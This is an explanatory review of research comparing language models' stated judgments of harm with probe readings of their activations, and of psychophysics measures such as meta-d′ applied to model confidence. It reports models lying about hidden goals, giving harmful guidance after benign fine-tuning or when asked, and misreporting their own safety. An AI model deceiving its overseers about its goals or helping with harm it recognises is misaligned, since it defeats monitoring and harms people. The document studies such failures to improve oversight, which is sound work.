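# Do language models' stated judgments of harm match their internal representations?

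## What is being compared, and why agreement cannot be assumed

A large language model is a program that produces text a piece at a time, and the companies that turn such programs into chat assistants train them to decline requests that could help someone do harm. There are two ways to find out how a model distinguishes harmful text from harmless text. One is to ask it, and its answer, in words or as a number, is its stated judgment. The other is to examine its activations, the numbers it computes while processing the text, to see whether they carry information about harm. Such information is an internal representation, even if it never appears in what the model says. Asking is easy, and it works on models whose activations outsiders cannot see, but how much we can trust the answers depends on how closely they match the internal representations.

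To find out whether a model treats a request for instructions on robbing a bank as harmful, a researcher can ask the model, send the request and see whether the model answers it, or run a small classifier on the model's activations. The last two methods can give different results, as Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) found in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable while Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open chat model from Meta, refused the request. The researchers then gave copies of the model a little extra training on ordinary data. After training on 1,600 general instructions from a dataset called Alpaca, one copy began its reply with a plan for the heist. Another copy, given the same amount of training on school mathematics problems, still refused. Nothing in either dataset suggested that robbing banks is acceptable. The classifier, which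 was fitted to the original model and not refitted, still classified the request as harmful in the copy that answered it.

Cao and colleagues did not ask the copies for a verdict in words. Bugaud (2026) came closer to that in *Unpredictable Safety*, using five open-weight models and 140 scenarios. Each scenario had two wordings, one asking the model to identify and analyse a harm and the other asking for help in committing it, and a judge model graded the replies from 1 to 5. In 79% of model-scenario pairs involving surveillance, the model scored at least 4 for identifying the harm and at least 3 for harmful guidance. For human trafficking the figure was 4%. Bugaud calls this "hypocrisy", which is a bit strong, because the analytical wording already told the model there was a harm to find. Products built on closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic complied much less often, 16.4% of the time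 on average in the worst domain. Still, a model can describe a harm competently in one conversation and help with it in another.

### Reading harm from activations

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, so "robbery" might enter as "rob" and "bery". The software surrounds the user's request with a few fixed tokens, called the chat template, that mark where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins.

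Each token passes through a stack of layers (32 in Llama-3.1-8B). At each layer, a token's activations can take in information from earlier tokens but not from later ones. In "how to rob a bank in a video game", the activations at "bank" therefore cannot reflect the words "in a video game", so researchers usually read the activations at the last token of a request or after it.

The residual stream is the list of numbers (4,096 in this model) that the model keeps for each token. Each layer adds its result to the list and passes on the sum. For example, if the list had only two numbers, (2, 0), and a layer added (1, 1), the next layer would receive (3, 1).

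A linear probe computes a weighted sum of a model's activations and compares it with a cut-off. For example, if the weights are 1 and −2 and scores above zero count as harmful, a request with activations (3, 1) scores 1 and is classed as harmful, while one with activations (1, 2) scores −3 and is classed as harmless. Researchers find the weights by fitting them to requests whose labels they know. Cao and colleagues used 432 harmful and 432 harmless requests for fitting, and another 288 of each for testing. They also warn that a successful probe shows that the activations contain certain information, but not that the model uses it.

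The usual score for a probe is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. If three harmful requests score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 and two harmless ones score 0.5 and 0.1, the harmful request scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83.

AUROC measures only ranking, so it can stay high even when a fixed cut-off starts to misclassify many items. Cao and colleagues applied their fixed probes to 138 retrained versions of eight models. At the last token of the chat template, the AUROC never fell below 0.981, but in the versions that had begun to refuse less, the original cut-off missed a median of 39% of harmful requests. A probe can also separate two groups well but agree poorly with another measure on single items. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports a probe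 that reliably told test prompts from deployment prompts, yet its scores barely predicted a judge's scores for individual prompts. Stated and internal judgments therefore have to be compared item by item, because high AUROCs for both would not show that they agree.

Researchers use steering to test whether information in a model's activations affects its output. They add a direction, which is a list of numbers, to the activations and see how the output changes. A common choice of direction is the average activation on harmful requests minus the average on harmless ones. For the two made-up requests above, this direction is (2, −1), and adding it to the harmless request's activation changes it from (1, 2) to (3, 1). In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), adding one such direction made chat models refuse harmless instructions.

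In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested how steering a model's internal representations affects its stated judgment of harm. According to their LessWrong post of the same title, they appended the question "Could this user prompt cause harm?" to harmless instructions, and the model answered "No". Steering along a harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly". Steering along the refusal direction mostly left it at "No", even though it tends to make the model refuse when it receives the instruction alone. So a model can refuse a request that it would describe as harmless.

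### What the judgment is about

The answer to "is this harmful?" depends on what "this" refers to. In an example from *Latent Safety Probes* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a user asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for a graphic depiction of domestic violence, and the model refused. A probe for harmful requests scored the prompt 0.998 out of 1, and a probe for unsafe replies scored it 0.069. Both scores were right, since the request was harmful and the reply was safe. Anyone who asked the model about the request and compared its answer with the score from the reply probe would have wrongly reported a large mismatch.

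A reply can become harmful partway through. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) considers two replies that share a harmless opening, after which only one turns harmful. Its probes score the text at every token as the model writes it, with some smoothing so that a single spike does not raise an alarm. A stated judgment usually covers the whole reply, so a fair comparison needs a probe score for the same stretch of text.

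A judgment can also concern what the model is about to do. Li and colleagues built a probe that reads only the prompt and predicts whether the model's reply will be unsafe. On Llama, it reached an AUROC of 0.983 overall and 0.973 among harmful requests alone, so it was not simply detecting harmful requests. The activations therefore predict whether the reply will be unsafe, but the model may not be able to put that prediction into words.

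The broadest judgment concerns the model's own character, meaning whether it is a harmful system in general. A model could answer every question about individual requests correctly and still describe itself wrongly. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) examines fine-tuned models and trains one probe on whether a model's replies were harmful and another on whether the model described itself as misaligned.

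### What to check it against

The obvious standard is a human label. For requests, labels usually come with the dataset; Cao and colleagues took their harmful requests from AdvBench and HarmBench, two public datasets for testing refusals. For replies, researchers rely heavily on other language models as judges, and the judges do not always agree. Cao and colleagues' two judges agreed 98.7% of the time on whether a reply complied. But in conversations where users pressed a model to agree with them, Li and colleagues' three judges had an average kappa of 0.44, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is full agreement.

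Models' self-assessments are easier to check on ordinary tasks, which have known correct answers. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had twelve models rate their effort, ability, confidence and so on from 1 to 10 after each task, then used AUROC to measure how well the ratings distinguished right answers from wrong ones. They take no position on whether the ratings reflect real self-monitoring. In *Metacognition in LLMs*, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) review attempts to apply psychological measures of metacognition (the monitoring and regulation of one's own thinking), such as meta-d′, to language models. Using these measures requires knowing which answers were correct, so a study of harm judgments would have to accept someone's labels as the correct answers.

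Behaviour is another possible standard, but it tests whether a model is consistent, not whether its judgments are correct. A model would pass this test if it called a harmless question about killing a computer process harmful and then refused to answer it. Behaviour is also hard to score. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, counted a reply as a refusal if it contained one of a list of stock phrases. They found that this method counted many replies as answers when they hedged, sanitised the content or declined in other words.

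Activations come closest to what the comparison is about, though a probe score is not a clean reading of a judgment. Mishra and colleagues write the score for a request x roughly as

s(x) = a·J(x) + b·P(x) + ε

where J is a judgment of the request, P rises with the model's propensity to refuse it, and ε is noise. Well-trained models refuse most plainly harmful requests, so on everyday data a probe with a large b looks as good as one with a large a. The difference shows when a persuasive wording makes the model less inclined to refuse. The score of the probe with a large b then falls too, just when an independent check would have been useful. Where the probe reads makes a difference: across 15 models, Mishra and colleagues found that scores at the end of the request were largely independent of each model's own refusals, while scores at the end of the chat template followed them.

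Probes also make mistakes. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), they flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that merely sounded harmful. If a model states that such a prompt is harmless and the probe disagrees, the model is right. Agreement can also mislead, because a stated judgment and a probe may agree simply because both follow the prompt's wording. Mishra and colleagues found that a classifier based only on word frequencies ranked harm better than Latent Guard, Zhao and colleagues' activation-based detector, in every model they tried.

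Researchers can also examine activations without probes. In *What the model knows but does not say*, Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues (2026) used a second model to translate a medical assistant's activations into sentences. These sentences described unsafe clinical requests as a safety concern while the assistant was still reading the requests. Sentences are easier than probe scores to compare with a stated judgment, but Hauke and colleagues acknowledge that the translating model may draw on its own knowledge instead of the information in the activations.

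### Why the answer and the activations can differ

The simplest explanation for a mismatch is that the information never reaches the output. *SafeDepth* (2026) reports that 62 of 200 harmful prompts registered as dangerous at the model's layer 20 but still ended in a harmful answer. In six combinations of prompt and layer, skipping a single later layer turned a safe refusal into harmful compliance. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, swapped parts of the activations between matched requests in OLMo-3 and found that refusal responded to a narrow signal of harm, while moral judgment drew on a much wider range of moral content. Llama behaved differently, so this pattern does not hold for all language models. These results are mostly about refusal, so it is only an inference, though a reasonable one, that stated judgments of harm can miss information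 in the same way.

Training may also have shaped the answer directly. If developers reward a model for describing itself as safe, it can learn to give that description whatever other information its activations contain. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) offers one way to look for this. It counts a model as believing a statement if the conversation contains clear evidence for it, if the model must have learned it to do well in training, or if the model asserts it once the smallest possible change has removed whatever pressure made it say the opposite. Applied to harm, the last criterion would mean asking the same question with and without the cue that triggers the trained answer.

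Asking a model to report an internal state can change that state. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, trained probes for four states, such as wellbeing and interest, in eight chat models, and asked the models to rate those states from 0 to 9 during conversations. The rating question shifted the probe scores by a median of 3.1 standard deviations compared with an ordinary next message. A question about the length of the previous reply shifted them just as much. The models' ratings matched the probe scores after the question far more closely than the scores before it. The study did not examine harm, but harm judgments are elicited in the same way, by appending a question and reading the answer.

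The model may also misreport strategically, giving a false answer because it serves some aim. Hollinsworth and colleagues studied two models that researchers had trained to have hidden goals. Both models denied having a particular goal, which only one of them had. A reader could not tell the lie from the honest denial, but a probe flagged 94% of the lies and 3% of the honest denials. This result does not show that the lies were strategic, because Hollinsworth and colleagues deliberately leave intent out of their definition. They count any statement the model believes to be false, whether the model was trained to repeat it or chose it to serve an aim.

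A model may answer "No, this is harmless" while a probe gives the request a high score for harm. Every one of these causes would produce that result, and so would a faulty probe or a probe for a different object, so we cannot tell from the mismatch alone which is responsible. Further experiments can help rule out some explanations. Researchers can read the activations both before and after the question, ask again without the pressure, compare the model with an earlier version of itself, or steer along the harmfulness direction to see whether the answer changes. Steering is the most direct of these tests. If a strong artificial push changes the answer, then information about harm can reach the answer, but it remains open whether the weaker, natural signal did so without steering.

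## How psychophysics measures knowledge of one's own judgments

Psychophysics is the branch of psychology that studies how well people detect stimuli, such as faint lights, and tell them apart. In many experiments, participants give an answer on each trial and then rate their confidence in it. Researchers use the answers to measure how well people distinguish the stimuli, and the ratings to measure how well they distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones. Researchers can do the same with a language model by giving it a series of requests and asking whether each one is harmful and how sure it is of its answer.

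The model's verdict on the request is a type-1 judgment. Its confidence is a type-2 judgment, because it concerns whether the verdict was right. No published study appears to have measured both for harm and compared them with a probe on the same requests, so the numbers below are invented. Suppose a model judges 500 harmful and 500 harmless requests:

| Request and verdict | Total | High confidence | Low confidence |
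|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, called harmful (hit) | 400 | 300 | 100 |
| Harmful, called harmless (miss) | 100 | 45 | 55 |
| Harmless, called harmless (correct rejection) | 400 | 300 | 100 |
| Harmless, called harmful (false alarm) | 100 | 45 | 55 |

### Separating ability from caution

The hit rate, H, is the share of harmful requests that the model calls harmful, here 400 out of 500, or 0.80. The false-alarm rate, FA, is the share of harmless requests that it calls harmful, here 0.20. Neither rate alone measures how well the model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, since a model that called everything harmful would have a perfect hit rate.

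Signal detection theory combines the two rates. It assumes that each request gives the observer a single number, called the evidence. The evidence follows a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) for harmless requests and another with a higher average for harmful ones. The curves overlap because some harmless requests look more harmful than some harmful ones. The observer answers "harmful" whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold, called the criterion c.

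The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is d′. If we put zero halfway between them, the averages lie at d′/2 and −d′/2, and the two rates are

H = Φ(d′/2 − c)

FA = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve (average 0, standard deviation 1) that lies below x. The function z reverses Φ, so z(0.80) is the point with 80% of the curve below it. Applying z to both equations and subtracting removes the criterion, and adding them instead removes d′:

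d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)]

In the example, z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.20) is −0.84, so d′ is 1.68 and c is 0. When the two bell curves have the same width, AUROC equals Φ(d′/√2), which is 0.88 here.

Suppose safety training makes the model more cautious and lowers its criterion to −0.5, without changing the evidence. The hit rate rises to 0.91 and the false-alarm rate to 0.37. Accuracy falls from 80% to 77%, but d′ is still 1.68. If training moved the criterion to +0.5 instead, the model would catch only 63% of harmful requests, with the same d′. So a model may call many harmful requests harmless only because it needs a lot of evidence before it says "harmful". Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, could usually shift a model's criterion on ordinary tasks just by stating in the prompt that one of the two answers carried a high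 risk.

The evidence in this theory is a modelling assumption, not something measured from the activations. It also means something slightly different for a language model than for a person. A person who sees the same faint light twice may give different answers, because perception is noisy. A model that always picks its most probable next token generally gives the same answer to the same prompt, so the spread of the curves comes mainly from differences between requests.

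### Separating right answers from wrong ones

The confidence ratings have their own hit rate and false-alarm rate. The type-2 hit rate is the share of correct verdicts that received high confidence, here 600 out of 800, or 0.75. The type-2 false-alarm rate is the share of wrong verdicts that received high confidence, here 90 out of 200, or 0.45. The model therefore reported high confidence more often when its verdict was correct.

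A finer rating scale gives more than one such pair. On a scale from 1 to 4, a researcher can first count ratings of 2 and above as high confidence, then 3 and above, then only 4. Plotting the type-2 hit rate against the type-2 false-alarm rate for each cut-off gives the type-2 ROC. The area under it is the AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones, with ties counted as half. The example has only one cut-off, and its area is 0.65.

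This area depends on how well the observer does the original task, though not on how readily they report high confidence. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, illustrate this with someone who guesses every answer. Half the guesses are right, but only by luck, so the guesser can't tell by introspection which ones they are. Galvin, Podd, Drga and Whitmore (2003) had shown more generally that, under signal detection theory, an observer's d′ and criterion determine the best type-2 ROC the observer could achieve.

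Barrett, Dienes and Seth (2013) found in *Measures of Metacognition on Signal-Detection Theoretic Models* that the type-2 area is largest when the criterion is so extreme that the observer gives the same answer on almost every trial. Consider a model that has learned to call nearly everything harmless. Its verdicts are wrong when the request is harmful and right otherwise, so rating its confidence amounts to detecting harm. Its type-2 area could then approach 0.88, the full type-1 AUROC in the example, even though its verdicts are useless. A researcher who looked only at the type-2 area might conclude that the model had unusually good knowledge of its own judgments.

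The formula for d′ doesn't suit type-2 rates because it assumes two bell curves of equal width, and the evidence behind right and wrong answers does not have that shape. Right answers to "is it harmful?", for example, come from the part of one bell curve above the criterion, so their distribution has a sharp edge. Putting the type-2 rates into the formula anyway gives a type-2 d′ of z(0.75) − z(0.45) = 0.80. Barrett and colleagues show that, for an ideal observer with a d′ of 1, type-2 d′ was 0.40 with one reasonable set of thresholds and 0.95 with another.

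### Why calibration and correlation are not enough

Most work on the confidence of language models measures calibration, which is how well stated confidence matches actual accuracy. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right on 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence. The model in the example is right 80% of the time, so it could achieve zero calibration error by attaching "80% sure" to all 1,000 verdicts. Those ratings would not help us choose which verdicts to check. Servajean and Servajean describe the opposite case, a participant who reports 100% confidence in every right answer and 99% in every wrong one. This participant is badly overconfident, but the ratings perfectly separate right answers from wrong ones.

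The Brier score, which is the average squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), takes some account of both. Fleming and Lau break it down as

Brier score = O + C − R

where lower scores are better. O is the variance of the outcomes, which depends only on accuracy; C is the calibration error; and R, called resolution, measures how far accuracy differs between confidence levels. In the example, 87% of high-confidence verdicts and 65% of low-confidence verdicts are right. If the model expressed its two levels as exactly 87% and 65%, C would be zero and R would be 0.011, for a score of 0.149. Saying 80% every time would score 0.160, which is only slightly worse. A model that was right 95% of the time and always said so would score 0.048, far better than either, without being able to pick out a single one of its errors.

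A related problem is that the correlation between confidence and accuracy depends on how readily a person or model reports high confidence. If we code right answers and high confidence as 1 and everything else as 0, the correlation in the example is 0.26. Suppose the same model becomes reluctant to report high confidence and reports it for only 225 right answers and 11 wrong ones. The correlation drops to 0.21, although the information behind the ratings is about the same. Fleming and Lau give the extreme case of a person too modest to report high confidence at all. They also cite simulations by Masson and Rotello in which gamma, a correlation measure long popular in memory research, could make two groups look different in self-knowledge when they differed only in how readily they reported high confidence.

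A single general question is even less informative. Fleming and Lau note that if a researcher asks a person once how good their memory is and compares the answer with test results, a large gap may come from reluctance to admit a weakness or from ignorance of it. The same holds for asking a model once whether it is good at recognising harm. Separating the two explanations requires many judgments, each with its own rating.

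### Working backwards to meta-d′

Meta-d′ measures how well confidence ratings distinguish correct from incorrect answers, on the same scale as d′ for the answers themselves. Maniscalco and Lau (2012) proposed it in *A signal detection theoretic approach for estimating metacognitive sensitivity from confidence ratings* because existing measures mixed self-knowledge with bias and with skill at the original task. Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal observer, who bases confidence on exactly the same evidence as the answer, would need to produce the real observer's ratings.

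In Maniscalco and Lau's (2014) *Signal Detection Theory Analysis of Type 1 and Type 2 Data*, the observer uses two further thresholds, one on each side of the criterion, and reports high confidence when the evidence lies beyond either one. Evidence near the criterion could easily have come from the other kind of request, so the observer reports low confidence.

In the example, the criterion is 0 and the ratings are equally good for both verdicts, so the confidence thresholds lie at equal distances from it, at t and −t. Consider only the requests that the model called harmful. Among the hits, the share with high confidence is the area of the harmful curve above t divided by its area above the criterion. Among the false alarms, it is the same fraction for the harmless curve. Writing m for meta-d′, we get

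0.75 = Φ(m/2 − t) / Φ(m/2)

0.45 = Φ(−m/2 − t) / Φ(−m/2)

A computer can solve these two equations by trying values, which gives m = 1.42 and t = 0.53. Substituting these values back gives Φ(0.71 − 0.53) / Φ(0.71) ≈ 0.571 / 0.761 ≈ 0.75 for one equation and Φ(−1.24) / Φ(−0.71) ≈ 0.107 / 0.239 ≈ 0.45 for the other.

The M-ratio is meta-d′ divided by d′, here 1.42/1.68, or 0.84. An M-ratio of 1 means that the confidence ratings use all the evidence behind the answers. Fleming and Lau interpret a value of 0.7 as a loss of 30% of that evidence between answer and rating, so the model in the example loses about 16%. An ideal observer with a d′ of 1.68 that was confident in 45% of its errors would be confident in 79% of its right answers, compared with 75% for the model.

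Real data are rarely this symmetrical. The requests that a model calls harmful give one pair of equations and those it calls harmless give another, and usually no single m satisfies both pairs. Maniscalco and Lau's method finds the m that best fits all four equations, keeping the criterion at the same position relative to d′. Barrett and colleagues also tried solving each pair separately and averaging the results, weighted by how often the observer gave each answer. The two methods agreed closely in most of their tests.

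Barrett and colleagues also tested meta-d′ on simulated observers. It fell below d′ when the observers' evidence faded before the confidence rating, and rose above d′ when they gathered more evidence after answering. In both cases, meta-d′ changed relatively little as the researchers moved the thresholds. The M-ratio cannot identify the cause of a low value. Fleming and Lau point out that it is lowered both by noise in the evidence and by confidence thresholds that vary from trial to trial.

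An M-ratio above 1 would suggest that a model's confidence ratings contain information about harm that its verdicts leave out. This could happen if training has pushed the model to call certain harmful requests harmless, but it gives those verdicts low confidence. Researchers could detect the extra information without access to the model's activations.

### Adding a probe

The M-ratio measures how well a model's confidence ratings reflect the evidence behind its stated verdicts. It doesn't measure information in the activations that affected neither the ratings nor the verdicts.

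Suppose a researcher trains a linear probe and tests it on the same 1,000 requests. It flags 93% of the harmful ones and 7% of the harmless ones, so its d′ is 1.48 + 1.48, or about 2.95. Dividing the d′ of the stated verdicts by the d′ of the probe gives 1.68/2.95, or 0.57. This stated-to-probe ratio is not a standard measure in metacognition research, but a comparison of stated and internal judgments needs something like it. The following cases, all invented, use the same probe:

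| Case | Stated d′ | meta-d′ | M-ratio | Stated-to-probe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 1.68 | 1.42 | 0.84 | 0.57 |
| Same verdicts, ideal ratings | 1.68 | 1.68 | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| Poor verdicts, ideal ratings | 0.51 | 0.51 | 1.00 | 0.17 |
| Poor verdicts, better-informed ratings | 0.51 | 1.68 | 3.32 | 0.17 |

The model with poor verdicts and ideal ratings calls 60% of harmful requests and 40% of harmless ones harmful. Its M-ratio is perfect because its ratings use all the information behind its verdicts, but those verdicts use little of the information the probe finds. A study that reported only the M-ratio would correctly conclude that the model has excellent knowledge of its own judgments, but this would not help anyone relying on those judgments to catch harm. In the last case, the verdicts are just as poor but the ratings are much better informed. We might expect this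 pattern from a model that has learned to deny harm without learning to sound sure about it.

When the stated-to-probe ratio is low, the shortfall is best read as an upper estimate of how much information about harm the model leaves unreported. A ratio of 0.57, for example, is consistent with a large gap but does not prove one. The probe has the advantage of being trained on labelled examples for exactly this task, while the model has to answer a question in words, perhaps using a different definition of "harmful". The probe may also be picking up on the wording of the requests, or on information that the model never uses.

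The ratio of the stated d′ to the probe's d′ also cannot show some disagreements. If the model had the same d′ as the probe but a much higher criterion, the ratio would be 1 even though the model called many requests harmless that the probe flagged. A comparison should therefore report both criteria and the item-by-item agreement. In the example, the probe misses 35 harmful requests and the model misses 100. Even if the model also misses all 35 that the probe misses, the probe flags 65 harmful requests that the model called harmless, and these should be examined further.

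### Assumptions that harm data can break

Meta-d′ requires a choice between two alternatives. "Is this request harmful or harmless?" offers one, but an open question such as "What is wrong with this request?" does not. Marking open answers as right or wrong does not solve the problem. Cacioli (2026) explains in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* that d′ and meta-d′ would then both come from the same table of correctness and confidence, which forces their ratio close to 1 regardless of the model's self-knowledge.

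The standard calculation also assumes that the two bell curves are equally wide. Barrett and colleagues think this assumption is safer when people distinguish two kinds of stimulus than when they detect whether something is present. Judging harm looks more like detection, because harmful requests range from obvious to heavily disguised and may well produce more varied evidence than harmless ones. Unequal widths can look like a difference in self-knowledge. In simulations, Maniscalco and Lau fitted the same data well either with unequal curves or with equal curves and better self-knowledge for one of the two answers. If a model's confidence seemed more trustworthy when it said "harmful" than when it said "harmless", the ratings alone would not be enough to tell which explanation was right.

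Psychophysicists also usually keep task difficulty roughly constant. Public sets of harmful requests mix blatant cases with subtle ones, so a model might look self-aware merely because it assigns high confidence to the blatant ones. Researchers can reduce this problem by grouping requests by difficulty and analysing each group separately, although each group then contains fewer errors.

The type-2 false-alarm rate is estimated from errors, and good models make few of them. In the example, 90 of the 200 errors had high confidence. That count would vary by about 7 from one test to the next by chance. A count of 83 would have given an M-ratio of 0.92, and a count of 97 would have given 0.76. A model that was right 99% of the time would make only ten errors in 1,000 requests, far too few for a useful estimate.

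Barrett and colleagues advise using meta-d′ only when the type-2 rates, and the hit and false-alarm rates implied by the fit, all lie between 0.05 and 0.95. Outside that range, a tiny change in the data can greatly change the result. After trials with simulated data, Servajean and Servajean chose to use 20,000 sentences per estimate for a task on which language models reached a d′ above 3. Few datasets of harmful requests are that large. Researchers with smaller datasets can make the task harder, or at least report the uncertainty, for instance with the Bayesian method described in *HMeta-d* (2017), which gives a range of plausible values.

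Finally, the result depends on the labels. If a label is wrong and the model is right, the model's justified confidence counts as a type-2 false alarm. Suppose that 40 of the 90 confident errors in the example (20 misses and 20 false alarms) were labelling mistakes. Correcting them raises d′ to 1.99 and meta-d′ to 2.03, so the M-ratio rises from 0.84 to 1.02. Mistakes in 4% of the labels would therefore account for the whole apparent shortfall. Labelling mistakes are a serious risk in studies of harm judgments, because people disagree about borderline requests. Even on factual questions, Cacioli had to revise a ranking of models after finding that the automatic marking was faulty.

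The M-ratio is an imperfect correction even when the assumptions hold reasonably well. Servajean and Servajean cite recent evidence that it still depends somewhat on task performance and general confidence. It also becomes erratic when d′ is small, because dividing by a number near zero magnifies errors. Fleming and Lau suggest taking its logarithm or using the difference between meta-d′ and d′ instead.

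### Measuring in bits instead

*Metacognitive Information Theory* (Dayan, 2023) proposes a measure that doesn't rely on bell curves. Metacognitive information, or meta-I, is how much a confidence rating reduces our uncertainty about whether the answer was right. This uncertainty is measured as entropy, in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an event that is certain has an entropy of 0.

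The verdicts in the example are right 80% of the time, which gives an entropy of 0.722 bits. Once we know the rating, the entropy is 0.559 bits for the 690 high-confidence verdicts, of which 87% are right, and 0.938 bits for the 310 low-confidence ones, of which 65% are right. The weighted average is 0.676 bits, so

meta-I = 0.722 − 0.676 = 0.046 bits

Like the area under the type-2 ROC, this number depends on how well the observer does the task, so Dayan offers two ways to adjust it. The first divides it by the information that an ideal observer with the same d′ would provide. This is similar to the M-ratio and again assumes bell curves. The second divides it by the entropy of the outcomes and doesn't need that assumption. In the example, the second gives 0.046/0.722, or 6%, meaning that the ratings remove 6% of the uncertainty about which verdicts are right. This isn't directly comparable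 to the M-ratio of 0.84, which is measured relative to an ideal observer rather than to the total uncertainty. An ideal observer with a d′ of 1.68 and only two confidence levels could not remove more than about 10% of that uncertainty.

Metacognitive information can be calculated for open questions as well as two-way choices. It also increases when an observer uses more confidence levels, provided the extra levels are informative, whereas meta-d′ does not. *Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognitive Efficiency* (2025), which tests the approach on a face-matching task, lists the absence of distributional assumptions among the approach's main advantages. However, the result depends on where the boundaries between confidence levels lie. Small samples also tend to inflate it, so researchers randomly shuffle the ratings to estimate how much information would appear by chance, then subtract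 that amount.

Dayan also simulated a case that resembles the comparison with a probe. One part of the simulated observer, the actor, chooses an answer, and another part, the rater, judges whether the answer is right. The rater receives a noisy copy of the actor's evidence and some evidence of its own. When the actor's d′ was 1 and the rater's own evidence was poor, the M-ratio was 1.7 and the ratings removed 12% of the uncertainty. When the rater's own evidence was good, the M-ratio rose to 4.5 and the ratings removed 70% of the uncertainty. Dayan argues that the actor's performance is then a poor standard of comparison, and that the share of uncertainty removed is more useful.

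A researcher could replace the model's confidence ratings with the probe's score and measure how much that score reveals about the model's mistakes. Suppose the probe in the example is right about 93% of the requests the model judges correctly and 93% of those it misjudges. The probe and the model agree on 758 requests, and the model is right about 744 of those. They disagree on 242, and the model is right about only 56. Knowing whether the probe agrees would remove 60% of the uncertainty about whether the model's verdicts are right, ten times as much as the model's own confidence does. With real data the advantage would probably be smaller, because the probe is likely to misjudge requests that the model misjudges. The comparison uses the same unit for the probe and the model's ratings, and it needs no assumption about how the evidence behind either is distributed.

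## What these measures show for language models on ordinary tasks

Researchers have applied these measures to language models, but on tasks such as telling positive sentences from negative ones. The results are the closest thing to a baseline for harm judgments. Some of the studies also made mistakes that are about as useful to know about as their findings.

### Two-choice tasks

Servajean and Servajean tested three models from 2025: OpenAI's GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, and Mistral-Medium-2508. In three separate tasks, each model judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted a "the" from it. In the same reply as each judgment, the model rated its confidence from 1 to 5. Each model judged 20,000 sentences in the first task and 10,000 in each of the others, with a new conversation for every sentence.

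| Task | Model | d′ | M-ratio | Type-2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative | GPT-5 | 3.24 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| | DeepSeek | 3.24 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| | Mistral | 3.27 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Speech or writing | GPT-5 | 2.31 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| | DeepSeek | 2.52 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| | Mistral | 2.30 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Missing "the" | GPT-5 | 2.84 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| | DeepSeek | 1.26 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| | Mistral | 1.24 | 0.69 | 0.55 |

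All nine M-ratios were reliably below 1. On Fleming and Lau's interpretation, the ratings lost between 10% and 35% of the evidence behind the answers. Judging whether a request is harmful is also a two-way choice about a piece of text, so a similar M-ratio for harm would be unsurprising. A value as low as 0.3 would be a reason to look for a cause specific to harm, such as safety training. A more precise prediction is hard to make because Mistral's M-ratio alone ranged from 0.69 on missing words to 0.90 on sentiment.

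The type-2 AUROC was higher for DeepSeek on sentiment (0.80) than for Mistral on speech and writing (0.67), even though Mistral had the higher M-ratio, because DeepSeek had the easier task. Across the nine combinations of model and task, the type-2 AUROC had a rank correlation of 0.9 with d′. If a model's confidence seemed more trustworthy on harm than on medical questions by this measure, the reason could be that harm is easier to recognise.

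Ratings can have a respectable M-ratio and still not be useful. On the missing-word task, Mistral's M-ratio was 0.69, but its type-2 AUROC was only 0.55, barely better than guessing. Outside the sentiment task, Mistral used essentially two of the five ratings. Ratings that rarely vary can't separate many right answers from wrong ones, even if the variation is informative, so they would be almost no help in deciding which verdicts to check.

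Models may also fail to use the information in their own ratings. *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (2026) reports that accuracy generally rose with self-reported confidence in most of the models it covers, but none of them consistently reasoned for longer when its confidence was low.

Servajean and Servajean then repeated the tasks with a warning that one of the two answers carried a high risk. On speech and writing, GPT-5's criterion was −0.13 without a warning, −1.21 with a warning about one answer and 1.00 with a warning about the other. At a d′ of 2.3, the shift to −1.21 would reduce how often GPT-5 gave the risky answer from 10% to 1% when that answer was wrong, and from 85% to 48% when it was correct. DeepSeek's criterion on sentiment changed little, from 0.21 without a warning to 0.14 with one warning and 0.31 with the other.

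A model asked about harm might likewise call far fewer requests harmless if the question warned against missing a harmful one. Warnings sometimes affected d′ as well. GPT-5's d′ on missing words differed by 41% between the prompt without a warning and one of the prompts with a warning. A harm study would therefore need to estimate both numbers again for each wording.

### How one study's conclusions changed

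Cacioli applied the measures to factual questions and drew different conclusions from the same answers in two 2026 versions of the study. The study used four small open models: Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B, and Llama-3-8B with and without the training that turns it into a chat assistant. Each model answered 8,000 questions from two public datasets, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, at seven temperatures, for a total of 224,000 trials. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each token.

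Cacioli measured confidence by the average log-probability of the tokens in each answer, not by having the models rate their own confidence. Confidence was therefore high when the model had assigned a high probability to the words it produced.

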